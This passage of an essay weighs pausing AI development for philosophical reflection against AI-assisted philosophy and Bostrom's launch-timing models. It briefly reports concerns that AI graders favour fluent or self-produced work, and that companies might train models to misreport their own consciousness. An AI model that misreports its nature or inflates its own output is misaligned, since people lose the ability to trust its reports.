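This is a little unfair. Montesquieu ridiculed the usual defences of slavery in 1748, about forty years before Britain had an organised movement against the slave trade. Activists also gave reasons in their pamphlets and petitions, even if they weren't professors.

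But circumstances mattered a great deal. Enslaved people in Haiti won their freedom by revolt, and slavery in the United States ended with a civil war. Historians still dispute how much economic interests contributed to abolition in Britain. A reasonable guess is that arguments shaped what people wanted to do, and that wars, revolts and political opportunities largely determined when they did it. More than two thousand years passed between Aristotle's defence of slavery and its abolition across most of the world, so this history doesn't show what moral philosophy can do in a decade.

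The comparison is even less encouraging for the questions a delay is meant to resolve. Enslaved people could testify, escape and fight, but people who don't exist yet can't, and digital minds may be unable to, or their makers may stop them. Protecting their interests would therefore depend much more on argument.

Dietrich also points out that philosophers still disagree about *why* slavery is wrong. This disagreement makes little practical difference when everyone agrees that slavery is wrong, but it could matter enormously in a new case, such as software that enjoys its work. That software may be no problem if slavery is wrong only because it makes people suffer, but it might be the largest slave population in history if it's wrong to own any person, however contented.

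### Recognising the answer and acting on it

Someone may already have found the right theory of population ethics, but the rest of humanity has no agreed way of knowing that they have. Chalmers says that on his more optimistic days he can convince himself that he has reached the truth on many of the big questions, but his colleagues haven't come to agree with him. A community knows something only if enough of its experts agree, or if it has good reason to defer to the few who are right.

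Philosophers disagree about how much progress their field has made. In a 2020 survey, 42% said there had been a lot, 47% a little and 4% none. This matters for a delay because somebody has to decide when to end it. Philosophical answers can't be tested the way a bridge can, so a government might wait thirty years without being able to tell whether it was any closer to one.

Agreement among philosophers also doesn't guarantee that anyone will listen. About 75% of the philosophers who answered the question in 2020 thought capital punishment was impermissible, but the United States and China still execute people. Leaders might take philosophers more seriously if they had stopped AI development specifically to hear from them, but would have no particular reason to listen if they had stopped it for safety.

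### What could make progress faster

The simplest proposal is to pay more people to work on the relevant questions. They would probably make some progress, since so few people have tried. One useful task that doesn't require exceptional talent is clearing up verbal disputes, in which two sides use the same word differently. Chalmers thinks such disputes are common, especially about free will and language, but he also thinks substantive disagreement often remains once everyone's terms are clear.

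Better institutions might also help. Philosophers may be rewarded more than scientists for disagreeing, and universities could change that. But simply rewarding agreement would produce more of it whether or not the agreed views were true. Chalmers doubts that social factors alone can explain why the human genome project succeeded and the mind-body problem persists. Over the past century, philosophers have also adopted formal logic, experiments and findings from neuroscience, which produced new insights but didn't settle the big questions.

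Dai pairs a pause with a more radical proposal to make people more intelligent. He expects each new group of enhanced people to speed up the work as they grow up. Some philosophers have argued that humans aren't clever enough for philosophy. One of them, Peter van Inwagen, thinks it would be a strange coincidence if human intelligence were only just sufficient for it. Chalmers answers that human intelligence does seem only just sufficient for advanced science and mathematics, so philosophy could easily be similar. If van Inwagen is right, ordinary people could wait a thousand years without making progress, and humans could make progress only through enhancement.

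Enhancing human intelligence to speed up philosophical progress would take a long time. Suppose that geneticists could safely produce much more intelligent children by 2030, which is very optimistic. Children conceived that year would turn 25 around 2056 and might do their best work years later. A ten-year pause starting now would end while they were still young children. A drug or implant for adults would be quicker, but nobody has one that makes people much better at philosophy. A pause that relies on enhancement would therefore probably last at least thirty years, and longer if the technology is late or if people want to see how the first children turn out before having more.

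It is also unclear how much greater intelligence would help. Chalmers observes that the ablest philosophers seem to disagree about the big questions roughly as much as everyone else does. This suggests that a modest increase in intelligence would not help much, though people far outside the present human range might be different. Enhancement is also morally contested. In 2020, 64% of survey respondents thought human genetic engineering permissible and 19% thought it impermissible. Anyone who adopts Dai's plan would have to settle that question before any enhanced philosophers exist.

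### What could make people worse at philosophy

Some critics of the long reflection fear that it would damage the thinking it is meant to protect. An engineer with a bad theory builds something that breaks, and a business that misunderstands its customers loses money. If a society stopped growing and exploring, fewer people would discover their mistakes in this way. Ideas might spread because they are fun to believe or because people fear the punishment for rejecting them. Without growth, one group could get richer only at another's expense, so people would have more reason to use moral arguments to win fights over resources.

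A reader commenting on *For A Deep Reflection* argued that people who reason for a long time without checking their conclusions against the world are likely to go wrong, because each step might be mistaken. If each step has a 2% chance of error, a fifty-step argument has only about a 36% chance of containing no mistakes. The reader would rather people reflected while they expanded into space.

MacAskill hopes that humanity would also learn from experience while it reflects. Different societies could try different ways of life, and people could move to the ones they preferred. Migration is decent evidence about which places are pleasant, but it can mislead. A society that raises no children might be very comfortable and attract many immigrants from a society that does raise them, even though the childless society couldn't survive without the other.

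The stagnation objection is a serious one against freezing the whole economy for centuries, even without Hanson's worries about the global government this would need. It is much weaker against pausing only AI, because scientists would still run experiments, companies would still go bankrupt and voters would still remove governments. People would lose only what they might have learned from using more advanced AI, though that could include a lot about digital minds.

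Any long delay risks value drift. Over several decades, the people who chose to wait would retire or die, and others would make the final decision. Bourget and Chalmers found signs of this turnover in philosophy. Views that gained more ground in departments than among the people who answered their survey twice were often more popular with younger philosophers. Sometimes the newcomers will have better values, as they did on slavery, but they won't necessarily be wiser. A European who in 1913 put off a major decision for 25 years would have left it to the governments of 1938.

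### If there are no moral truths

Moral anti-realists believe there are no objective moral truths. Chalmers has some sympathy with this view. If it is true, it would help explain why ethicists disagree, and it would change what people could gain by waiting.

People might still gain from more time to reflect even if moral realism is false. *For A Deep Reflection* compares morality to beauty, pointing out that someone who wanted to make the universe as beautiful as possible should think carefully first, even if beauty isn't objective. On this view, people make progress when they correct factual mistakes, notice contradictions in what they want and arrive at values they would endorse after more thought. For example, a person who supports factory farming only because they falsely believe that pigs feel no pain has made an error whether or not moral realism is true.

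But reflection may not lead a person to one particular set of values. The trolley respondents gave different answers depending on which case they read first. A realist can say that one order led more of them to the wrong answer. An anti-realist may have to say that someone could reflect carefully in either order, reach different values, and be mistaken in neither case. If so, some further years of reflection would change people's values without improving them.

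Anti-realism doesn't remove every question on the agenda. There could be a true answer to whether a digital mind feels pain even if there is no moral truth about what people should do about it. About 5% of survey respondents in 2020 held error theory, the view that ordinary moral claims are false. If error theory is right, people have no correct moral theory to find during a delay, though they could still learn more about what they want and how to get it.

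### How much error a year of waiting might remove

Chalmers guesses, optimistically, that if philosophers have changed their views in the right direction, the share of them with true beliefs about the big questions of 1809 was perhaps 10–20% higher in 2009 than in 1809. If those are percentage points, spread evenly over two hundred years, the gain is 0.05 to 0.1 points a year. The guess covers all of philosophy, including questions about God and knowledge that may have little to do with a good future.

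To apply the historical rate of philosophical progress to a delay, one has to assume that a civilisation's chance of locking in a serious error falls at the same rate as the share of philosophers who are wrong. If a well-funded effort during a pause made progress five times as fast as philosophers did in the past, and leaders acted on half of the findings, that chance would fall by roughly 0.13 to 0.25 percentage points a year. At the top of that range, the ten-point reduction in the earlier example would take forty years. At the historical rate, with leaders acting on everything, it would take one to two centuries.

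Progress may not be steady, however. Dai argues that if people have to solve several problems to get a near-best future, later years can be worth more than earlier ones. Suppose that each problem has a 50% chance of already being solved and that every decade halves the remaining chance of failure. For a single problem, the chance of success rises from 50% to 75% in the first decade and to 87.5% in the second, so the second decade adds half as much as the first. For four independent problems, the chance of solving them all rises from 6% to 32% and then to 59%, so the second decade adds slightly more than the first. Dai's numbers are only illustrative, and they imply much faster progress than philosophers have ever made. But if he is right that later years can be worth more, a short pause might achieve little even where a long one would be worthwhile.

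A defensible range for people without enhancement is zero to about 0.25 percentage points a year. The figure could realistically be zero because philosophers might work on the wrong questions, fail to convince one another, or convince one another but be ignored. It could be negative if values got worse during the wait. Enhanced people might eventually exceed this range, but probably not before the 2050s.

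## Whether AI would settle the questions sooner than waiting would

On the most optimistic estimate above, people without AI or enhancement would need forty years to cut the chance of a serious error by ten percentage points. AI might do the same in a year or two, in which case most of a long wait beforehand would be wasted. But nobody has a reliable way to check an AI's philosophy, and AI that is much better at engineering than at ethics could help people make bigger mistakes sooner.

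### Leaving the questions to more capable successors

In a discussion of "philosophy with a deadline" in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom argued that a discovery is worth only as much as having the answer earlier than we otherwise would. If machines much better at philosophy will exist within a few decades, a philosopher who spends a career solving the problem of free will brings the solution forward by only a few decades, after people have managed without it for more than two thousand years. Bostrom suggested leaving some of the eternal questions to our successors, who should be better at them, and working for now on making sure that we have competent successors.

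He was advising researchers on how to use their time, not on when to build AI, but the same reasoning counts against a delay. If AI could answer in a year questions that would take people a century, then waiting for people to answer them would give up a century of benefits and gain very little. This assumes that the successors are good at philosophy, and that nobody does anything irreversible before they have answered.

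*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, estimates that human research effort grows by about 4% a year and AI research effort grows at least 25-fold. AI research effort grows this fast because each year companies have about 2.5 times as much computing power for running AI, and each unit of it does about ten times as much work. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that a 600-fold increase in research effort over ten years would produce a century of technological progress in that decade, even with diminishing returns as the easy discoveries run out and researchers working at the same time get in one another's way. They think a decade with at least that much progress is more likely than not.

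They expect the greatest speed-up in subjects that don't depend on slow experiments, such as mathematics and computer science. Matthew Adelstein, writing as Bentham's Bulldog in *Can AI do philosophy?*, thinks philosophy should benefit too, because philosophers rarely need experiments. In *For A Deep Reflection* he suggests that AI-assisted reflection might eventually achieve more in a few years than humans could in a thousand. He calls this a "deep reflection" to distinguish it from Ord's "long reflection".

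The table compares these speeds with a pause in which people work without AI. It uses the historical rate from the previous section and again assumes that leaders act on half of what philosophers find.

| Who does the philosophy | Speed compared with the past | Fall in the chance of serious error each year | Time needed for a ten-point fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| People in a well-funded pause | 5 times | 0.13–0.25 points | 40–80 years |
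| AI that does a century's work in a decade | 10 times | 0.25–0.5 points | 20–40 years |
| AI that does a thousand years' work in five years | 200 times | 5–10 points | 1–2 years |

An AI that made a century of progress in a decade would be only twice as fast as the well-funded pause. AI has a decisive advantage only at something like Adelstein's speed, which he offers as a possibility. The table also assumes that more effort brings people closer to the truth. A 600-fold increase on Bourget and Chalmers's list would mean 4.6 million philosophers, who might develop their disagreements in more detail without resolving them.

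### Why technology might pull further ahead

Dai's main reply is that AI would also speed up technology, probably by more than it would speed up philosophy. A civilisation that got a hundred years of weapons research and ten years of ethics in the same decade might be in more danger than one that got neither.

In the 2019 discussion under *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty*, Dai argued that if people have made little progress on metaphilosophy by the time human-level AI arrives, the AI probably won't be much help with it either. Rohin Shah countered that if metaphilosophy is too hard for AI, that is no reason for people to work on it now, and if it isn't, people can tell the AI that they care about it and ask for help.

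Shah then pointed out that almost everyone expects technology to keep moving faster than philosophy, with or without AI, so Dai's argument holds only if AI makes the gap grow faster than it otherwise would. Shah thought AI might even shrink the gap. Animals have some capacity for technology and none for philosophy, which suggests that humans are only just capable of philosophy and that AI has more room to improve on them there than in technology. He admitted that this rested on intuitions that were "extremely fragile and probably wrong".

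Dai thought the gap would widen because there is more commercial demand for AI with technical skills than for AI that is good at philosophy. Shah answered that people already spend far more on technology than on philosophy, so that demand would only continue the present imbalance.

Shah and Dai also disagreed about what AI could learn from. Shah noted that philosophers have put a lot of writing on the internet, whereas real-world experiments produce very little data. Dai guessed that scientists and engineers had written at least ten times as much as philosophers, and said they can also find their mistakes by running experiments and simulations. He concluded that developers can push AI hard towards technical skill with little danger of it going "off the rails". Shah agreed, if developers train AI directly on each subject. If AI has to learn through human reasoning instead, he thought Dai's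 point was a reason for pessimism about metaphilosophy, but not for expecting technology to gain more.

Seven years later, the argument about feedback looks like the best one in the exchange. AI has improved most where computers can check the answers. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of extremely difficult maths problems. In a November 2026 essay for Forethought, James Tillman describes models that keep improving when they get far more computing power for a task than they ever used in training. He expects this to work best where small improvements are easy to recognise, as in maths and cybersecurity. Using a hundred times as much computing power may produce a proof in maths but only a hundred times as many arguments in population ethics.

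Dai still sees the danger. In June 2026 he discussed with Forethought whether the wisdom of the leading AI systems will inevitably lag dangerously behind their ability in coding, maths and science. But he has also said it is plausible that AI will speed up philosophy and strategy more than science, because scientists will have to wait for experimental results.

These two considerations may apply at different times. While developers still depend on clear feedback to improve AI, its technical skill will probably grow faster than its philosophical skill. Once AI is highly competent at everything, the need to run experiments may slow technical progress and let philosophy catch up. This is speculative, but if it is right, the gap will be widest in the first years after transformative AI arrives, which is when an early lock-in would happen.

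### The lack of a proof checker

Mathematicians can use a program called Lean to check proofs. Someone writes out the theorem and every step of the proof in a formal language, and Lean accepts the proof only if each step follows from the earlier ones by fixed rules. In 2026 AI systems proved several conjectures that had been open for decades, and Lean verified a number of the proofs. People could accept those proofs without trusting the AI, as long as they checked that the formal theorem meant what they thought it meant.

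Programmers can often check easily whether their work has improved. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes an experiment in which people spent eight hours making an AI training script run faster, each with a randomly assigned AI model. People with Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what others achieved in eight with Opus 4.6, a speed-up of 1.8 times. METR could compare their progress by timing the scripts, but there is no similarly simple way to measure whether a theory of personal identity has improved.

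Philosophers have proved that several attractive principles of population ethics cannot all be true. AI could prove many more theorems of this kind and have Lean check them, but people would still have to decide which principle to give up, which is the problem with premises that Chalmers described.

Timothy Williamson regards philosophy as one science among others, no more different from them than they are from one another. If he is right, AI that can do the other sciences might be able to do philosophy too. But AI learned maths quickly because it got quick and reliable feedback, and classifying philosophy as a science wouldn't give AI that kind of feedback on philosophical work.

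Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026) suggest a partial way around the problem in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*. They call a question conceptual if nobody has access to the right answer or an accepted method for finding it, but people can still make progress by debating arguments. They think arguments are easier to judge than conclusions. For example, someone who doesn't know whether utilitarianism is true can still see that an objection about infinite amounts of happiness hardly matters to a version that covers only finite amounts.

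### How well AI judges arguments and does research

Cooper and colleagues tested how well AI models rate critiques of arguments. They collected 951 critiques of 442 short texts about ethics, decision theory, the philosophy of mind, politics and other subjects. Six people rated the critiques, with Emery Cooper rating nearly all of them, and AI models then rated the same critiques. The main score measures how often a model puts two critiques of the same text in the wrong order, counting bad mistakes more heavily. Random guessing scored 0.173, and GPT-5, the best model tested, scored 0.080, a little under half as much.

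An argument in one of the texts is meant to derive a moral conclusion from purely factual premises. The premises are that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline, and that all of her beliefs are true. The conclusion is that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline. One critique is that the first premise already contains an "ought". This is wrong because that premise only reports what Aunt Dahlia believes. The moral claim is hidden in the second premise, which implies that people ought to do whatever she thinks they ought to do. Three human raters gave the critique 0, 0 and 0.05 out of 1, while Claude Opus 4 gave it 0.9 and called it excellent.

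Both Shah and Dai could find support in the results. Models that are better in general were also better at judging philosophical arguments, which suggests that some philosophical skill comes with general ability. But models did hardly any better when they used "thinking", the long private reasoning that has helped them greatly in maths. With thinking, Claude Opus 4.1's score went from 0.090 to 0.086 (lower is better) and Claude Sonnet 4's went from 0.098 to 0.112, both changes within the margin of error. Cooper and colleagues guess that developers train models to think mainly on maths and coding, and that the skill doesn't carry over to philosophy.

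The test has some weaknesses. The long critiques that the researchers wrote are almost always strong, and AI-written ones are disproportionately weak, so a model could do well just by recognising the style. The main ranking also measures agreement with one person. All the models tested date from 2025 or earlier, so models from late 2026 would probably do better.

Judging an argument is also easier than deciding what to investigate and doing the work. Epoch AI, a research organisation, gave six models 11 realistic tasks based on its own work, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). It graded the results by the standards it expects of human work. In October the top models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65% (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*).

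In November, Hong (2026) published results for newer models in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, but none of the six models met the employee standard on any task. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work.

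None of this was philosophy, but philosophers need to do the same things, and they get less feedback from the world when they do them badly. But the best score rose by 17 points in about a month, so it would be rash to base a thirty-year plan on what AI couldn't do in November 2026.

Some philosophers who use AI are enthusiastic about it. In an interview with Robert Wiblin recorded in February 2026, MacAskill discussed how "absurdly useful" ChatGPT is for analytic philosophy. Adelstein places current models above most undergraduates and somewhere below PhD students. These opinions fit the test results, since a research assistant can save a philosopher a lot of time without being able to settle any of the big questions.

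### Ways to check an AI's philosophy

Adelstein thinks there is about a 60% chance that people could, in principle, build AI that discovers the right answers to important moral questions, but he doesn't say when. One of his reasons is that humans can do some philosophy because they are clever, even though evolution never selected their ancestors for being right about ethics or the nature of time. AI might acquire the ability in the same way, and developers could also train for it deliberately.

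He acknowledges that good reasoning may only make someone's beliefs more consistent. An AI that starts from bad moral assumptions could end up with a consistent but terrible theory. An AI that has never felt pain might also fail to see why pain is bad, although it would probably pick up that judgement from human writing.

Adelstein describes a method for training better AI philosophers. Human philosophers grade AI on its reasoning rather than its conclusions, and developers use the grades to train models that are slightly better at philosophy than the graders. Those models then grade the next generation, and so on. This works only if graders can recognise better philosophy than they can produce. Adelstein thinks they can, because many people who can't do philosophy at Derek Parfit's level can still tell that he was an outstanding moral philosopher.

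Moorhouse, who interviewed Adelstein for Forethought's podcast, doubts with good reason that this kind of recursive self-evaluation works as well as it needs to. A grader that slightly prefers fluent arguments to sound ones will train a student with the same preference, and the student becomes the next grader. A weak chess player who can't follow a grandmaster's moves can still see who won, but philosophy has no equally clear outcome that could be used to correct a bad grader. Epoch's finding that models preferred their own work to better human work suggests that AI graders already have a similar bias.

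The people who grade the first generation of AIs on moral questions could also be the problem. Adelstein and Moorhouse discuss the risk that people will reject AI whose moral conclusions seem weird to them, and so lock in something mediocre. Aristotle, who defended slavery, might have given poor marks to an AI that condemned it.

Carl Shulman proposes that developers train several superintelligent AI systems to follow different rules for forming beliefs, which Adelstein calls epistemic constitutions. One system might give a lot of weight to intuitions about particular cases, and another might prefer simple general theories. Developers would test the systems on questions with checkable answers, in areas such as maths, physical science and forecasting, and would then trust the best performers' answers to philosophical questions.

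This seems better than trusting whichever AI argues most eloquently. But the rules that produce good forecasts may not produce good ethics. Simple theories that fit the data tend to predict well, but the closest thing ethics has to data is people's intuitions, and philosophers disagree about how much to trust them. Shulman's plan also needs superintelligent systems, so nobody can carry it out while AI development is stopped.

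People could also check whether AI systems with very different rules reach the same conclusion, which would be some evidence that it is true. The strength of this evidence depends on whether the systems' mistakes are independent. Suppose that five systems each have a 60% chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly. If their mistakes are independent and all five agree, they have an 88% chance of being right. Now suppose that half the time all five repeat whatever their shared training data suggests, which is also right 60% of the time. When all five agree, they are then right only 62% of the time, which is barely better than asking one system. Today's models learn from much of the same human writing, so the second case may be closer to reality.

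Disagreement between models is also hard to interpret. In *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models*, Ocampo, Nyiranziza and Ceolin (2026) asked twelve publicly downloadable models which of two arguments was better. Some agreed closely with the large model Llama-70B and others only weakly, but both groups matched human judgements about equally well. So when two models disagree about an argument, their overall track records may not show which one to believe.

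### Decisions that come before the answers

MacAskill and Moorhouse support leaving some problems to AI. For example, nobody should spend years searching for a drug by hand if AI will soon find it in a week. But they argue that people can't leave everything until superintelligence arrives, because some decisions will come first. A small group might use moderately capable AI to seize a country, and would then control whatever superintelligence came later. Countries may agree on rules for outer space within the next few years, and the last major agreement has lasted nearly sixty years almost unchanged.

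Relying on AI is particularly difficult when the question is whether digital minds are conscious. Companies may create enormous numbers of these minds before anyone knows the answer, and people might ask the AI systems themselves. But companies would find it convenient to train their systems to deny being conscious or to say that they enjoy serving people. If they did, an AI's testimony about its own moral status would be very weak evidence, however good the AI was at philosophy in general.

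AI would also speed up philosophy more than it would speed up the people who have to act on it. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the past century happening ten times as fast. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. AI might likewise produce a thousand years' worth of moral philosophy in five years, but voters and politicians would have only those five years to understand it, and they might dislike its conclusions.

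People could postpone some irreversible uses of AI until they had the answers and had taken them in. For example, MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest an international agreement not to send settlement probes beyond the Solar System, at least temporarily or without widespread approval. People would have the AI's help throughout the delay.

### When a delay would be worth most

If AI turns out to be as good at philosophy as Adelstein hopes, a year of reflection after it exists would be worth about forty times as much as a year before. In that case, for philosophical purposes, people should build capable AI first and then delay before doing anything irreversible, rather than delay building it.

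If AI turns out to be bad at philosophy, deploying it before the philosophical questions are settled could be a disaster. The questions would be as open as before, but people would be able to make their mistakes permanent, and rivals would be pressing ahead. It would be even worse if nobody noticed the failure, since people might lock in an error more confidently if a superintelligence had recommended it.

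AI advice doesn't have to be very reliable to be worth taking. Suppose good advice would cut the chance of serious error from 75% to 35%, and bad advice would raise it to 90%. Following the advice is then better than ignoring it if the advice has more than about a 27% chance of being good. If that chance is 60%, following the advice would reduce the chance of serious error to 57%. But this comparison is for people who already have the AI. People deciding whether to build it also have to consider that, without it, they would be much less able to make an error permanent.

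Deploying AI too early is harder to correct than waiting too long, because it may be impossible to reverse. People who wait too long can still build the AI later, although they will have lost everything it could have done in the meantime. This favours pausing before deployment, so that a developer could find out whether AIs with different epistemic constitutions agree about anything before millions of people depend on them. Persistent disagreement would at least be a visible sign of failure and a reason to wait longer.

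How much anyone could learn this way depends on lead time. If a developer were six months ahead of its rivals and used all of that time for philosophy, it could reduce the chance of serious error by 2.5 to 5 percentage points at the fastest speed in the table. If AI did only a century's work in a decade, the reduction would be 0.13 to 0.25 percentage points.

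## Deaths and other losses to people alive during a delay

If a developer spends a six-month lead on philosophy, everyone else waits six months longer for whatever its AI could do for them, and some people will die during the wait. About 170,000 people die each day, or 62 million a year, mostly from ageing and disease. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom weighs these deaths against the danger of launching superintelligence too early.

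Bostrom compares building superintelligence to operating on a patient who has severe heart disease. The operation might kill the patient, but without it the disease will. Waiting for a better surgeon can make sense, as long as the patient is likely to live until the surgeon arrives. Other writers have compared building superintelligence to Russian roulette, but that comparison leaves out the danger of waiting, because someone who refuses to play Russian roulette is safe.

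### Whether to launch at all

The simplest version of the choice is between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. Bostrom assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average. If the launch succeeds, medicine gives everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. That is roughly 0.07% a year, and people whose risk stayed at that level would live about 1,400 more years on average. If the launch has a probability x of killing everyone, it raises life expectancy when

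(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any x below about 97%.

His general formula also covers quality of life. Launching is better than never launching if

x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁) / (q₁ × m₀),

where m₀ and m₁ are a person's yearly chances of dying before and after a successful launch, and q₀ and q₁ measure how good a year of life is before and after. If life after the launch is twice as good, the limit rises from 97% to 98.6%. It depends much more on how many years people gain. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%, or 67% if life also became twice as good.

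The 97% limit horrified some readers, and one of them replied with a thought experiment. Suppose a machine would certainly kill 97% of humanity and give each survivor 1,400 years. Life expectancy would be the same as in the gamble, but almost nobody would switch the machine on. The gamble may be even worse, because if it fails nobody is left to have children. Bostrom answered that the simple model shows only when a launch raises life expectancy, not what risk is acceptable. He added that killing people at random may be wrong in a way that letting technology advance is not. Both points are fair, but they imply that average lifespan alone is not enough to decide whether to take the risk.

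Average life expectancy also doesn't show who gains. If only one person in ten received the treatments and everyone else kept their 40 years, the average would be 176 years and the limit would still be 77%, but nine people in ten would be risking their lives for no extra years. Bostrom acknowledges that the leading country and the people who build the AI might benefit more than others, but leaves that problem out of his paper.

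### How long to wait for a safer launch

People don't have to choose between now and never. In Bostrom's timing model, safety researchers remove a fixed proportion of the remaining risk each year, while people keep dying at the usual rate. Waiting a little longer is worthwhile as long as

p × (m₀ + r) > m₀ − m₁,

where p is the current chance of catastrophe and r is the rate at which safety work reduces it.

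Suppose a launch today would have a 50% chance of killing everyone, and researchers remove 10% of the remaining risk each year. Launching at once gives people a life expectancy of 700 years. Waiting 9.4 years raises it to about 910 because the chance of catastrophe falls to 19%, even though a fifth of the people alive today die before the launch. Waiting any longer would lower life expectancy.

Long waits make sense only in a fairly narrow range of cases. If researchers could remove 90% of the risk each year, the best wait in this example would be 1.7 years, because little risk would then remain. If they could remove only 1% a year, it would be best to launch at once, since many people would die before the launch became much safer.

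Bostrom then changes his assumptions about what people want from their extra years. The table gives the best wait in four cases, and each row adds an assumption to the row above.

| Assumption | 20% risk, falling 10% a year | 50% risk, falling 10% a year | 50% risk, falling 1% a year | 80% risk, falling 1% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every year of life counts equally | 8 months | 9.4 years | None | 14.3 years |
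| People discount future years by 3% a year | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 29.1 years | 75.8 years |
| Life is twice as good after the launch | None | 6.7 years | None | 27.1 years |
| People are averse to risk | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 4.4 years | 31.7 years |

Discounting makes people more patient because it reduces the value of the longer life they would gain from a successful launch. At 3% a year, a 1,400-year life is worth about 33 undiscounted years and a 40-year life is worth 18, so a successful launch is less than twice as good as no launch, instead of 35 times as good. If life after the launch is also much better, people become impatient again, because waiting means spending more years in the worse life.

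Risk aversion slightly lengthens most of the waits. Few people would accept a coin toss that would either double their remaining lifespan or kill them, and Bostrom uses a typical degree of risk aversion from health economics research. People that cautious would still launch at a 21% chance of killing everyone if the risk started at 50% and fell by 10% a year.

But these waits are probably too short. Bostrom gives everyone the same 2.5% chance of dying each year, because that rate gives an average of 40 more years of life. At that rate, more than 200 million people would die next year, over three times as many as actually will. Most people are not yet old, so the real death rate is only about 0.75% a year. Far fewer people would therefore die during a delay of a few years than in his model.

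The correction changes the advice a lot. If the launch risk falls by 10% a year, people in Bostrom's model should launch once it is below 19%, but with the real death rate they should wait until it is about 6%. The correction matters less for delays of several decades, since by then most people alive today would be old or dead.

### Who has most to lose by waiting

The best launch date for an average person may be much too late for someone with cancer. If the launch risk falls by 10% a year, the same formula implies that someone who expects to live five more years should accept an immediate launch if the risk is below 65%, while someone with 60 years left should accept it only if the risk is below 13%.

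Bostrom argues that old, sick and poor people should generally want an earlier launch than people who are healthy and comfortable. They have less to lose if the launch goes wrong, and the old and the sick may not live to see a safer one. Many ethicists give extra weight to benefits for people who are badly off, and governments that did the same would launch sooner than the table suggests. Bostrom finds that people in poor countries have fewer years left on average than people in rich countries, even though poor countries have younger populations.

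Someone might object that an 85-year-old, unlike a child, has already had a full life. If living much beyond 70 adds little to a life, superintelligence has less to offer, and the young have the most to lose from a failed launch. Bostrom accepts that the best wait would then be significantly longer. But he suspects that people think this way because old age now tends to bring illness, loneliness and pain, which superintelligence might be able to cure.

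He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year to spend the rest in excellent health. This is good evidence that very old people value staying alive even in poor health, but not that they would risk their grandchildren's lives to do so.

Bostrom writes that a grandmother might want a later launch for her grandchildren's sake, while they might want an earlier one for hers. He guesses that these concerns roughly cancel out.

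### Why the pause should come late

Before superintelligence exists, safety researchers have to study weaker systems and guess which of their methods will still work. Once a superintelligent system is ready to deploy, they can test it directly and use it to help with the research. Bostrom expects a burst of progress at this point, followed by a slowdown as researchers run out of easy problems.

In one of his scenarios, the system is already available, and researchers reduce the risk at a rate of 70% a year for just under four months, 25% a year for the next year, 5% a year for five more years and 2% a year after that. If the risk starts at 50%, it falls to about 35% by the end of the first period and 26% by the end of the second. The best time to launch is then, after a pause of 1.3 years, because progress has become too slow to justify more deaths. The best pause is less than four months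 if the risk starts at 5%, and 6.3 years if it starts at 80%.

It can even be worth building the system sooner, because safety work is much more useful once the system exists. Suppose the system would normally take ten years to build, and safety researchers would remove only 5% of the risk each year until then. If the risk starts at 50% and developers can build the system immediately, they should do so and then pause for 1.3 years. People would then get superintelligence 8.7 years early. This reasoning underlies Bostrom's advice to build quickly and then pause, though he warns that badly implemented pauses could do more harm than good.

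He also argues against fixing the length of the pause in advance. If developers can test the system during the pause, they should launch sooner when it keeps passing and later when it keeps failing. This works for safety only if the tests are informative and leaders are willing to act on the results. Adjusting a delay this way would be even harder for philosophical questions, because there are no such tests for them.

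### If people are waiting for philosophy instead

In all of these models, people wait because launches become safer over time, and nobody benefits from a better theory of ethics. To find out what a philosophical delay would do for people alive today, one has to replace the safety progress in the models with philosophical progress, which is much slower.

On the earlier estimate, a well-funded pause without AI would cut a 75% chance of serious error by at most 0.25 percentage points a year, or about a third of one per cent of the remaining risk. At that rate, people in Bostrom's timing model should wait only if the chance of catastrophe is above 86%. The threshold would be 69% if philosophers removed 1% of the remaining risk each year and 93% if they removed 0.1%.

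In the running example, the chance of locking in a serious philosophical error is 0.5 × 0.75, or 37.5%. People alive today would therefore be better off not waiting for unaided philosophers, even if such an error were certain to kill them all. Using the real death rate lowers the 86% limit to about 63%, which is still above 37.5%.

Most philosophical errors wouldn't kill anyone. A civilisation that was wrong about population ethics might leave billions of galaxies empty while everyone now alive lived very well. Other errors could badly hurt people alive today. Suppose people copy their minds into computers expecting to wake up there, but a copy of a mind is a different person. Everyone who did this and destroyed their body would die, even though the copies would report that the procedure had worked. People could avoid this by delaying uploading until they understood personal identity better,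 and they could still have cancer drugs in the meantime.

A pause looks better if AI does the philosophy. At the fastest speed considered earlier, a thousand years of philosophical work in five years, AI might remove 7–13% of the chance of error in its first year. At the real death rate, a short pause before deployment would benefit people alive today if a locked-in error would reduce the value of their future lives by more than about 12–24%. At Bostrom's higher death rate, the threshold would be 39–69%. An error about what makes life go well could easily be that serious, but an error about how many people should exist probably wouldn't be, at least for people who already exist.

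Some readers objected that Bostrom treats death as the worst thing that could happen. With superintelligence, cruel rulers might keep people alive and miserable for centuries. That would be worse for each victim than dying, and preventing it could justify a much longer wait. Leaving this risk out of the models is a serious omission, but the risk supports waiting for philosophical progress only if that progress would stop such people from taking power. Better security and fairer political institutions seem more likely to do that.

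### What one year of delay costs

Suppose that AI-led medicine would eventually cut yearly deaths from 62 million to 31 million. A one-year delay could then lead to many deaths, even though new drugs have to go through years of clinical trials before they save many people, because the delay would also postpone the trials and everything that follows from them.

In this example, deaths fall over three years. The figures are in millions.

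| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 | Total |
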